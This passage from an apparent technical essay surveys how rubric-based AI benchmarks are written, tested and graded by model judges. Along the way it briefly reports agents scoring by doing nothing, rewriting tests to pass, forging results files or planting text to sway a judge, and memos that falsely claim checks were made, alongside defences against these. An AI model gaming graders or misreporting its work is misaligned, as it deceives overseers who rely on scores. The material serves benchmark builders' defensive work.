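*Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks from ByteDance, also uses the opposite form, in which a response earns points for avoiding a mistake. Its published legal rubric has 13 items worth 7 points each, and three of them begin with "Must not". A blank response makes none of those three mistakes, so a judge that applied the items literally would give it 21 of 91 points, or 23%. The same weakness let an agent score 38% on tau-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing. Deducting points for mistakes avoids this weakness because a blank response starts with no points.

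### Who writes the rubric

Benchmark builders divide the work between experts and models differently. At one extreme, physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria. At the other, *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used models to derive criteria from real financial documents.

| Benchmark | First draft | Revision and checking | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | Physicians | 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations |
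| PaperBench | Two research engineers per paper | Colleagues, then one of the paper's authors | 8,316 criteria for 20 papers |
| XpertBench | A model | An expert revises, and a second expert reviews | 1,346 tasks, with 17 criteria on average |
| sudo L7 | Senior software engineers | Another engineer reviews | 60 tasks, with a median of 22 criteria |
| FinProBench | A model | Automatic checks and model judges | 20 tasks, with 38–49 criteria each |

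OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries on HealthBench, according to Inspect Evals. A typical conversation has about ten criteria, most of them specific to that conversation. But 34 consensus criteria, which cover critical behaviours on which physicians strongly agree, recur across 3,671 conversations. A specific criterion can fit its case closely, but bad wording is easier to find in a recurring one because it produces many more verdicts for each model tested.

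Each PaperBench rubric is a tree whose top item states that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. Engineers split that item into smaller requirements, and split those again, until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The smallest rubric has 69 pass/fail items and the largest has 1,963. Each rubric took several weeks. An author of the original paper then corrected the rubric and clarified details that the paper had left out. This kind of help is hard to get, and the team had to approach 42 authors to find 20 who would take part.

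For XpertBench, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each list of criteria from the task and an expert's reference answer. Experts then revised the list so that each item was specific, contained only one requirement, and had an unambiguous true-or-false answer. They labelled each item essential, important or optional and gave it a weight from 1 to 10. Senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. Most lists have 15 to 40 items, but the average is 17, so many are probably near the bottom of that range.

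The published examples show how hard such rules are to enforce. One item in the finance rubric combines two requirements by asking the response both to say that Northrop Grumman turns profit into cash more efficiently than Lockheed Martin and to relate this to its management of working capital. In the biology rubric, three of the 30 items, worth 10 points each, reward essentially the same explanation of why an enzyme failed to cut some DNA. The education example pairs a request for a dialogue between Confucius and Socrates with a rubric for a lesson on reading digital clocks. This is probably a mistake in preparing the paper, because the same dialogue appears again under humanities.

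Model-written drafts save time, but experts who start from one may overlook what it leaves out. The sudo L7 engineers instead started from a failure by a leading model. In one task, the user asks the agent to fix a typo in a configuration file. The rubric rewards the agent for noticing that deploying the fix could replace a load balancer, the component that distributes traffic among servers. The user doesn't mention this risk, so someone who knows such systems has to add the criterion.

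In FinProBench, Wang and colleagues tried to recover such unstated standards without asking experts. For each financial occupation, a model read at least 20 documents that practitioners had written and kept the features found in at least 60% of them. They then checked how many standards from other documents the resulting rubrics covered. For 30 common occupations, the rubrics covered 90.7% of the standards, barely more than the 89.2% covered by a model that saw only the task prompt. For 27 more specialised occupations, the gap was much larger (99.1% against 78.0%). The test favours the method, however, because the standards came from documents of the same type. A feature that most documents share may also be a habit rather than a mark of quality, and no practitioners checked the results.

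### Expert-written and model-written rubrics in LH-Bench

In *Beyond Binary Correctness*, Chandwani and Gupta (2026) compared an expert-written rubric with a model-written one on the same work, using part of their benchmark LH-Bench in which agents turn Figma designs into working web pages. Three judge models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2) graded the records of 92 runs. The model-written rubric had eight items and the expert-written one had four, each scored from 1 to 5 instead of yes or no. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured with a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, averaged 0.46 with the model's rubric and 0.60 with the experts'.

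The difference may have little to do with who wrote the rubric, because the number of items and their anchors changed too. The model's rubric used general labels from "Inadequate" to "Expert", while the experts tied their scores to things a judge could find in the record, such as whether the agent created a file of colours and fonts before it built the page's components. A model told to write four items with observable anchors might have done as well. The improvement also came almost entirely from pairs that included Gemini. Agreement between Claude and GPT rose only from 0.63 to 0.64.

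Higher agreement between judges doesn't by itself show that a rubric is better. Judges would probably agree almost perfectly on whether a file of colours and fonts exists, but an agent can build an excellent page without one. When a human expert compared finished pages in pairs, the expert's preferences agreed with the judges' scores on the experts' rubric barely more than chance (kappa 0.06). This may be partly because the rubric covers how the agent worked, whereas the expert looked at the result. But the separate scores for the finished pages agreed with the expert's preferences only slightly better (kappa 0.08). Chandwani and Gupta don't give the same figure for the model-written rubric, so we can't tell from their results which rubric was closer to the expert's view.

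In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a model rewrote the clauses on which the judges had disagreed, guided by the judges' explanations. This may be why the clearer wording raised agreement only among the judges. A fairer comparison of experts and models as rubric writers would give both the same number of items and the same instructions about anchors, then compare the resulting verdicts with those of independent experts.

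### How finely to split

The main argument for splitting an overall judgment into yes/no questions is that small questions are easier to answer consistently. Malaquias et al. (2026) write in *Prosa* that an overall score makes the judge combine many aspects of a response into one number, which limits reproducibility and obscures the reasons for the score. Splitting also gives credit for partial success and shows where an attempt failed.

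But splitting a criterion can also change the score. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examines this in HealthBench Professional by splitting a P-point criterion with N parts into N criteria worth P/N points each. Suppose a reply meets two of the three parts of a 6-point criterion. If the criterion requires all three parts, the reply earns 0 points before the split and 4 after it. If any one part is enough, the reply earns 6 points before and 4 after. Splitting an "and" criterion can therefore raise scores, while splitting an "or" criterion can lower them. The webhook criterion should stay whole for this reason. If it were split, an agent that saved every message would lose points for not warning about a loss that could no longer happen.

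Wang and colleagues object to splitting everything into single facts, arguing that this produces unwieldy rubrics of more than 1,000 items for complex financial tasks. They don't report a measurement, but PaperBench's largest rubric shows that rubrics can be that long. They allow graded criteria instead, such as one that awards 0 to 4 points for listing four measures of an investment's risk and return (volatility, drawdown, Sharpe ratio and beta).

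This disagreement is smaller than it seems. A count from 0 to 4 is the sum of four yes/no answers, so the criterion combines four atomic ones, unlike a 1-to-5 rating of "depth", which has no such parts. The judge gives one verdict instead of four, which is cheaper but makes an error harder to trace. In its own results, FinProBench converts the judges' verdicts to yes or no, counting a criterion as met if it earns at least half its points. A report that lists two of the four measures therefore scores the same as one that lists all four.

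Experimental evidence on splitting is mixed. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that splitting can hide omissions, citing Zhang's *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026). Zhang had judge models decide how well a reference text supported an answer. Where completeness mattered, judges that split the *answer* into separate claims did worse than judges that assessed it as a whole, presumably because a missing fact isn't among the answer's claims. But splitting the *reference* and looking for each of its claims in the answer was 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points more accurate than the overall judgment on one set of questions, and about as accurate on another. It used 28–69% more tokens (units of text a model processes).

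A rubric resembles the split reference because both start from what a good answer should contain. Zhang's results therefore support splitting a rubric more strongly than the survey suggests, but they are not conclusive. On 60 examples that one person labelled less strictly, judges that split the answer did slightly better than judges that assessed it whole.

How finely to split criteria also depends on the judge. Starace and colleagues expect more reliable judges to need less splitting. For now, a reasonable rule is to split a criterion when its parts can fail separately and a user of the work would care which part failed.

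### What a list of small items can miss

A list of criteria that each check one part of a response can miss problems in how the parts fit together. For example, an invoice memo could give the unpaid total as £41,300 in its first paragraph and £43,100 in its last. A judge looking for the correct total would find it and might pass that criterion, and the other criteria don't cover the second figure. The finance director, however, could no longer trust the memo because it contradicts itself.

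Criteria can also depend on one another. If the memo identifies the wrong invoices, a well-worded recommendation about them has little value. Wang and colleagues award points for some criteria only if the work is consistent with the earlier results those criteria depend on. In PaperBench, later criteria depend on earlier ones, but the rubric doesn't specify these dependencies, and the paper suggests that future rubrics should.

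A list of criteria also does not establish which ones matter most. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes two correct answers to a question that compares 66 with 11. One is complete but not concise, and the other is concise but incomplete. If the rubric does not prioritize either quality, a judge that calls one answer better is applying its own preference. The experts should decide which quality matters more when they set the weights.

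A judge model that grades single criteria well may still be poor at choosing the better of two attempts. Heiner and colleagues compared three judge models with a software engineer. Each model agreed with the engineer on 85–86% of 293 verdicts on single criteria. When choosing the better of two attempts, Gemini 4 Argon agreed with the engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, but GPT-6 Astra agreed on only 9. With so few pairs, GPT-6 Astra's agreement rate is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 32% to 84%).

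Builders can cover some of these gaps with criteria about the whole work. For the invoice task, one such criterion could be "No figure in the memo contradicts another figure in the memo or the workbook". It is atomic, although the judge has to read the whole memo and workbook to answer it. Builders can also keep the original broad requirement as an unscored heading above its parts, as *From Structure to Validity* allows. If an expert finds work that meets every part but not the heading, the list is missing a criterion.

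## Testing a rubric before it is used

A rubric can follow every rule for wording criteria and still give misleading scores. For example, each item about the invoice memo may be atomic and self-contained, while no item covers the recommended next step. Builders can find many such faults before they grade any real attempts. They can try to cheat the rubric, compare it with rubrics others wrote independently, look for items graders disagree on, and have experts review it.

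### Nine defects

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric faults into nine kinds. Three experts first criticised real rubrics without a prepared list of faults. A model proposed categories from their comments, and the experts revised these over four rounds and 85 rubrics, until new rubrics revealed no new kinds of fault. The examples below apply these categories to the invoice memo.

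| Defect | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Nothing explains what a word of praise means | "The memo is clear and professional" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check a fact without the answer | "The unpaid total is correct" |
| Non-atomic | One item combines several requirements, with no partial credit | "The memo names the unpaid invoices and explains the mismatch" |
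| Missing criteria | No item covers something the task requires | The rubric has no item about the next step |
| Rigid | An item is stricter than the task | "The memo lists the unpaid invoices in a table" |
| Redundant | Two items reward the same thing | "Puts the main point first" and "Opens with the key finding" |
| Hackable | Padding earns points | "The memo describes at least ten checks" |
| Misaligned | An item grades something nobody asked for | "The memo recommends new accounting software" |
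| Miscalibrated weighting | The points don't reflect importance | 5 points for headings and 1 for the unpaid total |

Subjective, ungrounded and non-atomic items mainly make grades inconsistent. The other six defects can produce consistent grades that measure the wrong thing, so high agreement between judges doesn't rule them out. *Are We Grading Properly?* also lists "low signal", meaning a rubric gives nearly the same score to responses of clearly different quality.

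Related rubric items are not always redundant. A workbook has to open before anyone can compare its totals with the source records, but it can open and still have wrong totals, so the two requirements measure different things. Aich and colleagues suggest testing for redundancy by removing one of the related items. If the removal changes only the number of points and not what the rubric evaluates, the item was redundant.

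### Planting defects in sound rubrics

Aich and colleagues tested whether a rubric's defects can be detected from its content by planting defects in 60 expert-written rubrics, half from Terminal-Bench and half from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. They made 720 faulty versions, each with one type of defect in about a quarter, half or three-quarters of its items. They tested one of the nine types, miscalibrated weighting, separately.

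They then calculated 17 measures for each rubric. One of these builds on the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. Each member of a panel decides whether an item is essential to the task, and the ratio for that item is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

where N is the size of the panel and n_e is the number of members who call the item essential. The ratio is 1 if everyone does and −1 if nobody does. In a panel of five, three votes give 0.2. When the researchers rewrote half of a rubric's items to reward surface features such as length or keywords, its average ratio fell by 0.70.

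A simple statistical classifier used changes in the 17 measures to identify which of eight defects a rubric had, and was right 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which had to name the defect after reading the task and the rubric, was right 56.7% of the time. But the comparison favours the classifier, because it could use the differences in the measures between each faulty rubric and its sound original. A builder with a new rubric has no sound original to compare it with, so the 75.0% doesn't indicate how well the method would work in practice.

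Claude's errors are more useful to someone building a rubric. It recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound, and it correctly identified none of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded items. A builder who asks a model what is wrong with a rubric will therefore usually be told that something is wrong, even if the rubric is sound.

The measures can also be misleading. Merging several items into one makes a rubric worse, but it raised the items' average relevance because a merged item covers more of the task. A builder who selects rubrics by average relevance would therefore favour those with merged items.

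Aich and colleagues also compared the points for each item with the panel's view of which items were essential. The panel's five "experts" were characters played by GPT-5.5. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed this comparison, the items the panel considered less essential tended to carry more points. This shows that the model disagreed with the rubrics' human authors about priorities, and the model may have been wrong.

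For a simpler check, builders can work with their own experts to choose an essential requirement, then calculate the score of a response that fails it but meets all the others. In the 60 original rubrics, a response that failed only the essential item worth the fewest points kept 95% of the points on average. The calculation leaves out gating criteria, which would prevent such a high score.

This research damaged sound rubrics rather than repairing faulty ones, so it doesn't show how much repairs would change the scores of AI systems. Other evidence suggests that the gains from repairs can be small. *From Structure to Validity* tested model-written criteria on 750 pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Selecting improved versions of the criteria raised the share of pairs in which the rubric favoured the better response from 48.1% to 49.9%, which is still poor.

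Fixing a rubric can also make it worse. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether agents can write software documentation that experienced technical writers would accept. The team tried to merge overlapping criteria, but this sometimes removed important distinctions, so they kept the overlap.

### Independent expert review

Three experts independently audited every task in SWE Atlas, a coding benchmark that combines tests with rubrics. Raghavendra and colleagues dropped each rubric item that at least two of the experts called invalid, over-prescriptive or ambiguous. These labels cover misaligned, rigid, subjective and ungrounded items, but voting on existing items can't reveal a missing one. An expert who considers items one at a time may also overlook redundant items and bad weights.

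Requiring two votes to drop an item protects sound items but misses more of the subtle faults. Suppose each of three experts has a 30% chance of noticing a fault, independently of the others. There is a 66% chance that at least one notices it, but only a 22% chance that at least two do. If each expert also wrongly objects to 10% of sound items, the two-vote rule drops about 3% of them, while a one-vote rule would drop 27%. A builder can get most of both benefits by dropping or rewriting items with at least two objections and discussing those with one.

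Review is especially important for items that a model wrote. Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHQA*, used a model to generate about 160,000 rubric items for 21,400 research questions in 75 fields, mostly with the help of published survey articles. They recruited 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise to check a sample. The annotators could flag an item for any of four reasons:

- It is difficult to judge.
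- It is unclear.
- It is empty or unspecific, for example because it only rephrases the question.
- It contains an error, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

The model wrote some items from the question alone and others from the question and a reference answer based on a survey article. Items written from the question alone were flagged most often for vague, unclear or wrong content, at 11%. Some of them required an answer to discuss invented papers, so no honest answer could meet them. Code can catch part of this problem. Yifei and colleagues automatically removed from the final rubrics any item that cited a paper they couldn't match through a Google Scholar search.

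The annotators also rated how much worse an answer would be if it left out what an item asked for. They expected a worse answer for only 69–74% of the items, depending on how the model had produced them. An item can therefore be clear and accurate but too unimportant to include, and reviewers should have a way to say so.

### Attack and calibration

Experts who read a rubric may not foresee how someone could exploit it. FrontierCode therefore uses deliberately bad solutions to test the rubric as well as the code checks. It also tests the rubric with a valid solution written to differ from the reference solution. If the rubric rejects this solution, the rubric is too rigid.

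Each author then writes four more solutions, meant to get different scores between 0 and 100%. Lu and colleagues explain that a unit test doesn't need this step because it sorts solutions into correct and incorrect, so a builder can check each one separately. Two working solutions can get different rubric scores, so the builder has to confirm that the better one scores higher. This comparison directly tests for low signal and bad weights.

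A rubric's author learns the most from solutions that score in the middle of the range. In FrontierCode, missing a single gating criterion reduces the score to zero, so an author can easily produce a 0% solution without learning anything about the other items. Two decent solutions with different faults are a better test, because the rubric has to rank them as an expert would.

Calibration is also partly circular if the same person writes the rubric and the solutions, because that person knows which items each solution will miss. A second expert can reduce this problem by ranking the four solutions before seeing the rubric. Random rubric scores would have only a 1 in 24 chance of matching that ranking.

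FrontierCode has outside reviewers. An experienced team leader reviews each task, followed by a Cognition researcher. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. But the announcement has no figures on how many criteria were changed by the attacks, the calibration or the reviews, so we can't tell which step is most useful.

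A rubric's builder can also test it by grading human work that has already been accepted in practice. If such work fails, the rubric may be too strict or the work may be faulty, so the builder has to investigate each failure before changing the rubric. Liu and colleagues give four examples of published project documentation that failed a critical criterion for good reason. In one, a user who follows the instructions for the cost-monitoring tool OpenCost stores a password in one section of the system and runs the program that needs it in another, where the program can't read the password.

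### Coverage in both directions

The best way to find missing criteria is to have an expert write a separate rubric for the same task and compare the two. DoGBench did this because models had written its rubrics. The maintainers of several software projects commented on anonymous attempts at documentation tasks. A model turned their comments into draft criteria, and the maintainers edited these, added and removed some, and approved each one. Neither the maintainers nor the models that generated the original rubrics had access to the other's rubrics.

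| Comparison | Criteria | Covered | Missing | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' criteria, looked up in the generated rubrics | 242 | 220 (90.9%) | 17 (7.0%) | 5 (2.1%) |
| Generated criteria, looked up in the maintainers' rubrics | 361 | 216 (59.8%) | 137 (38.0%) | 8 (2.2%) |

The top row shows how much of what the maintainers wanted the generated rubrics include. The 17 missing criteria are probable gaps, and a builder should add them unless there is a good reason not to. The five conflicts may be more serious, because the rubric may penalise something a maintainer would approve.

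The bottom row shows how many generated criteria a maintainer also thought of. The 40% without a match are not necessarily wrong. Of these 137 criteria, 76 are routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated, such as following the project's formatting rules or not inventing commands. The other 61 may be useful additions or unnecessary demands. When experts later reviewed the generated rubrics, they often agreed with criteria they hadn't thought of, but Liu and colleagues describe this review as limited.

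The 90.9% figure also has limits. Only one maintainer reviewed each task, and maintainers had different priorities. For example, one preferred pages that contained everything a reader needs, while another preferred to introduce details gradually. The maintainers also started from existing attempts, and the models used such attempts to find gaps in their draft rubrics, so both could have missed a requirement that the attempts didn't reveal.

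A builder can also check whether the differences affect the scores. When Liu and colleagues graded the same attempts with both sets of rubrics, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.755, and 85.0% of pairs of attempts at the same task ranked the same way under both sets. The generated rubrics are therefore a reasonable substitute for comparing systems, although they would reverse about one comparison in seven.

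Knowing how far two experts' rubrics overlap would help us interpret the 59.8%. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. Its benchmark has 615 questions based on business school cases, with rubrics that a model generated from the instructors' solutions. Three people with experience of grading such work wrote their own rubrics before they saw the generated ones. These averaged 10.7 criteria, and two rubrics for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria.

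A difference of about a third in the number of criteria is large, given that the graders had the same question and model solution. But the number of criteria doesn't show how much the rubrics differ in content. Two ten-item rubrics could have nothing in common, and a seven-item rubric could assess the same things as an eleven-item one.

Because of such differences, the three human graders' scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%. Across the sample, the human scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the automatic scores. Human and automatic scores were within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human graders.

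These figures come from only ten assignments. The graders rated every generated rubric "acceptable" or "mainly acceptable", but even if all ten were sound, up to about 26% of the benchmark's rubrics could still be bad. For a new benchmark, it would be better to have two experts write separate rubrics for a few dozen tasks and measure how much the rubrics overlap. The builder can then judge whether a generated rubric differs from an expert's more than the two experts' rubrics differ from each other.

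### Agreement as a filter

Expert rubrics are expensive. DoGBench's maintainers needed 30 minutes to an hour for each one, even though they knew the software. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, instead generate far more items than they need and let three models select them. They took 104 questions that users had put to a financial research service, collected reports from ten AI products for each one, and had models write 14,450 yes/no items based on these reports. Two filters then reduced the number:

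| Step | Rule | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | None | 14,450 |
| Consistency | Three judge models give the same verdict as one another on each of the ten reports | 3,687 (25.5%) |
| Distinguishability | At least one report passes and at least one fails | 2,600 (18.0%) |

To check the models' verdicts, three financial analysts with about ten years of experience each graded a sample of 4,052 item-report pairs. The models were unanimous on 3,436 of these, and the analysts were also unanimous on 2,867 of those 3,436. The two groups gave the same verdict on all but 38 of the 2,867 (98.67% agreement).

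The 98.67% excludes the 569 cases in which the models agreed with one another but the analysts didn't. With those cases included, a unanimous verdict by the models matched a unanimous verdict by the analysts 82% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, the analysts were divided, so the models' agreement made a debatable question look settled.

The usual objection to this kind of filter is that it favours easy items, and the evidence supports this. The models were unanimous on about 85% of the combinations of item and report in the sample. If their disagreements were spread at random, an item would have a 19% chance of unanimous verdicts on all ten reports. The rule therefore removes many items because of one or two borderline reports, and borderline cases are probably more common for items about the quality of an analysis than for items about whether a report includes a figure. When one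 model graded the same reports three times, its verdicts changed on 10.0% of the items about insight and 6.9% of those about following instructions. Of the 3,687 items that passed the consistency filter, 1,056 were so easy that all ten reports met them.

The distinguishability filter removes these easy items, but it also removes 31 items that no report met. Some of these may be the benchmark's hardest valid requirements, which a better system could meet later. A builder should check such items by hand and keep the valid ones. Some items that every system meets, such as a ban on invented figures, are also worth keeping because a future system may fail them.

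Like the filter in *CalibratedRubric*, this one misses errors that all the judges share. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that their "gold" items are reproducible and informative but not proven correct. *From Structure to Validity* shows how large this problem can be. When researchers selected revised criteria only for how consistently judges applied them and how well they separated good responses from bad ones, 17.84% of them failed a check of whether they were valid for the task. Applying that check first necessarily removed all of these, but kept only about half of the improvement in consistency and separation.

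Leaving out any one of the three judges barely changed FinResearchBench II's ranking of the products (a rank correlation of 0.988). But this stability doesn't answer the objection, since a set of easy items with shared errors can also produce a stable ranking. Disagreement between models is most useful for finding items that a person should check, and it's a poor idea to skip the other tests because the models agree.

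### One criterion through all four tests

Suppose the builder of the invoice task starts with the criterion "The memo claims no check that the agent did not make." The judge will have the memo and the transcript of the agent's actions.

In review, two of three accountants call the criterion ambiguous. If the memo says that the agent checked all 120 invoices, they don't know whether running a script over the files counts as checking them. Under SWE Atlas's rule, the builder would drop the criterion. But no other criterion covers false claims, so the builder rewrites this one: "Every check that the memo reports appears in the transcript. Checking the invoices with a script counts."

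The builder tries to exploit the criterion with a memo that says only "Reconciliation complete". It passes because it reports no checks, so the builder replaces the criterion with a deduction for false claims, and a memo no longer earns points for leaving checks out. To calibrate the deduction, the builder writes four memos of different quality, and an accountant ranks them without seeing the rubric. One memo is excellent except that it claims the agent checked all 120 invoices when it checked 50. The accountant ranks this memo third, but it scores highest on the rubric because the false claim loses only 1 point out of 20, so the builder increases the deduction.

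**Coverage.** Two other accountants write their own rubrics for the memo. Both include an item about false claims, so the criterion is covered. One also includes an item requiring the memo to state which checks the agent couldn't complete. The builder's rubric has no similar item, and adding one also deals with the lazy memo.

To test agreement, three models apply the criterion to ten new memos. They agree on nine and disagree on the tenth, which says the agent "reviewed" every invoice when it had read only the amounts. The builder keeps the criterion and adds a note that a review must include the supplier, the amount and the date. A strict filter would delete the criterion because of this one memo.

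An accountant then checks the nine unanimous verdicts against the transcripts and finds one that is wrong. According to the memo, the agent confirmed the formulas were live. The transcript contains the command for this, but the command ended in an error. All three models had accepted the claim because the command was there. The builder adds to the rubric that a failed command doesn't count as a check, and tests the new wording on another ten memos.

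## Having a model apply the rubric

Even a well-tested rubric can give different scores depending on which model applies it, what that model can see and how many criteria it grades at once.

### A grading run in sudo L7

sudo L7, the benchmark of 60 tasks by senior software engineers, has an unusually thorough grading procedure. Heiner and colleagues describe these steps:

1. When the agent finishes, a program saves the transcript and every change the agent made to the code.
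2. In 44 of the 60 tasks, the program runs code checks. These are usually the project's own tests, but some tasks have a linter, a type checker or a hidden test. The program flags failures that existed before the agent started.
3. The program stops any processes the agent left running. The rubric is now in the container, where the agent never had access to it.
4. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, receives general grading instructions, the task author's notes on the codebase, the output of the code checks and all of the task's criteria.
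5. The judge investigates. It reads the transcript, opens files and runs the code, and in 17 tasks it can load the application in a browser.
6. For each criterion, the judge returns a pass, a partial or a fail, with a reason that cites evidence such as a moment in the transcript, a file or the output of a command.
7. Ordinary code adds the severity levels and works out whether the attempt passes.

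The cited evidence lets a person check a disputed verdict without repeating the whole investigation. The judge doesn't have access to the severity levels, so it can't grade an attempt leniently because one more fail would make the whole attempt fail.

The judge works in the same container the agent used, so an agent could leave text there to influence the grade. The software therefore labels the output of the checks as data and ignores any instruction files the agent left. It also takes the grade directly from the judge's reply rather than from a results file, which the agent could have forged.

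### Test output as evidence

The judge in sudo L7 reads the test output as evidence, and test results don't count as scores. In most coding benchmarks, by contrast, an attempt fails if it doesn't pass every test.

This protects valid solutions from faulty tests. If a test fails only because it expects a different function name, the judge can recognize that the code works. The judge also receives the agent's changes along with the test results, so it can detect when the agent rewrote a test to make it pass.

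A judge can also fail work that passes every test. In one task, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split a donation among several organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and 267 tests and four browser tests passed. But the app already had this feature, and the agent had come across its code. The rubric rewards pointing out the existing feature and asking what the user needs.

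Scoring with a model judge is less repeatable than scoring with code. The judge can dismiss a real failure or accept the agent's excuse for it. Every score also depends on the judge, so replacing it can change the scores of old attempts. Heiner and colleagues don't report how often their judge overruled a test, or how often it was right to. A builder who uses this design should count the cases where the judge overrules a test and have an engineer review them.

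When a check is well tested, there is little reason to let the judge affect its result. In the invoice task, the builder can use code alone to grade the five file requirements and still send the code's output to the judge, which needs it to assess the memo's claims.

### What the judge can see

Other benchmarks give their judges less information. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) describes a method for generating rubrics, and its judge receives only a response and one criterion. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) tests agents on a simulated computer containing one person's emails, bookings and bank records, and *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside et al., 2026) does the same with a simulated iPhone. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) tests everyday errands, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records.

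| Benchmark or method | What the judge works from | Criteria at a time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubricon | The response, without the task | One | A single word, yes or no |
| MyPCBench | The task, every action and every screenshot | One | Success or failure |
| iOSWorld | The task, every action, every screenshot and the final answer | All | Met or not met, with a reason |
| ShellBench | The files the agent created or changed, which the judge opens itself | One per turn | Pass, fail or ambiguous |
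| sudo L7 | The transcript, the code, the check output and the author's notes | All | Pass, partial or fail, with cited evidence |

A judge that only reads the record costs less to run, and anyone can reconstruct its exact input, but it will miss whatever the record leaves out. A judge that opens files can check whether a workbook contains live formulas, and one that runs code can observe what a program does.

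An investigating judge may look at different things each time, though. When Koc and colleagues repeatedly graded 40 unchanged submissions, six sometimes passed and sometimes failed. A submission must meet every criterion to pass, so a different verdict on one criterion can change the overall result. On individual criteria, the judge agreed with human annotators 89.9% of the time. Neither Koc and colleagues nor Heiner and colleagues graded the same attempts with a judge that could only read, so it isn't clear how many errors the extra access prevents.

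The correct answer may be the most useful thing to give a model judge. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese exams and grade the answers. For 12 of the questions, Lin removed parts of the rubric and measured how far the judges still agreed. The measure is 1 when scores depend only on the answer being graded and 0 when they depend only on who graded it. Agreement was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, agreement fell to 0.628 and the average score rose by 7.4% of full marks.

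Giving the judge a reference answer suits exams better than open-ended work, where the judge may penalise a good solution for being different. ShellBench does not show its judge the reference answer. sudo L7 gives its judge background notes, which help it identify errors without holding every agent to one solution.

### How accurate judges are

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark for testing LLM judges. Each of its 2,458 items has one AI output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets the criterion. Of these, 1,615 concern research answers, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 concern records of coding agents at work, which average 49,400 tokens.

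The criteria come from four existing benchmarks. The team removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as one that demanded the "most up-to-date" information but gave no date to check it against. Two groups of people then labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4% of items (kappa 0.808), and the team settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

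The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages how often the judge passes items that people passed and how often it fails items that people failed. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the coding agents met 698 of the 843 criteria. A judge that passed everything would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

The table gives the best and the median balanced accuracy among the 18 judge models for each category.

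| Domain | Category | What the criterion concerns | Best judge | Median judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Format | Structure and presentation | 96% | 94% |
| Research | Numbers | Dates and quantities | 94% | 91% |
| Research | Logic | Reasoning and conditions | 96% | 87% |
| Research | Facts | Factual evidence | 94% | 89% |
| Coding | Task | The requested outcome | 87% | 81% |
| Coding | Planning | Keeping track of progress | 93% | 81% |
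| Coding | Tools | Correct use of tools | 90% | 76% |
| Coding | Rules | System and project rules | 89% | 76% |

Overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on research (94.7%) and GPT-5.4 on coding (89.4%). The two groups of people averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best models were about as accurate as people. The human figures are slightly too high, because any mistake both groups made became part of the final labels. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. But RuVerBench leaves out subjective criteria, so a judge may do worse on a full professional rubric.

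Coding records are harder to judge because the evidence is spread across dozens of steps, including failed attempts and later repairs. The judge has to check every edit to decide whether an agent always read a file before editing it.

Two kinds of error were most common. In partial satisfaction, the judge treats partial evidence as enough to meet a criterion. For example, one criterion required the agent to combine similar tests into one test with several inputs. GPT-5.4 passed the work because a few tests were written this way, even though others still repeated one another. In requirement expansion, the judge adds a demand that isn't in the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described GitHub's filters for copied code because it didn't explicitly call them a necessary precaution.

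Notes for the grader can address both errors by stating that every instance must comply and that no particular wording is required. Which point to emphasize depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding records, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient. On research answers, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were the lenient ones.

### One criterion or several at a time

Grading several criteria in one call saves money because the judge reads a long record only once. In RuVerBench, this had small and mixed effects on accuracy for research answers but greatly reduced it for coding records. Every tested judge lost accuracy on coding records with four or five criteria per call, and Kimi K2.6 lost 31 percentage points with four.

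The researchers ran this test on a fifth of the data, which contains only about 30 unmet coding criteria. One changed verdict can therefore move a judge's result by a couple of points, but losses of 20 or 30 points are too large to explain this way.

sudo L7 has a median of 22 criteria per task and gives them all to the judge together. Its judge can return to the files for each one, which may avoid the problem, but a builder who copies this design should regrade a sample one criterion at a time. ShellBench's approach of one criterion per turn is a reasonable compromise, because the judge keeps what it has already read.

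### Judging a whole run or each screenshot

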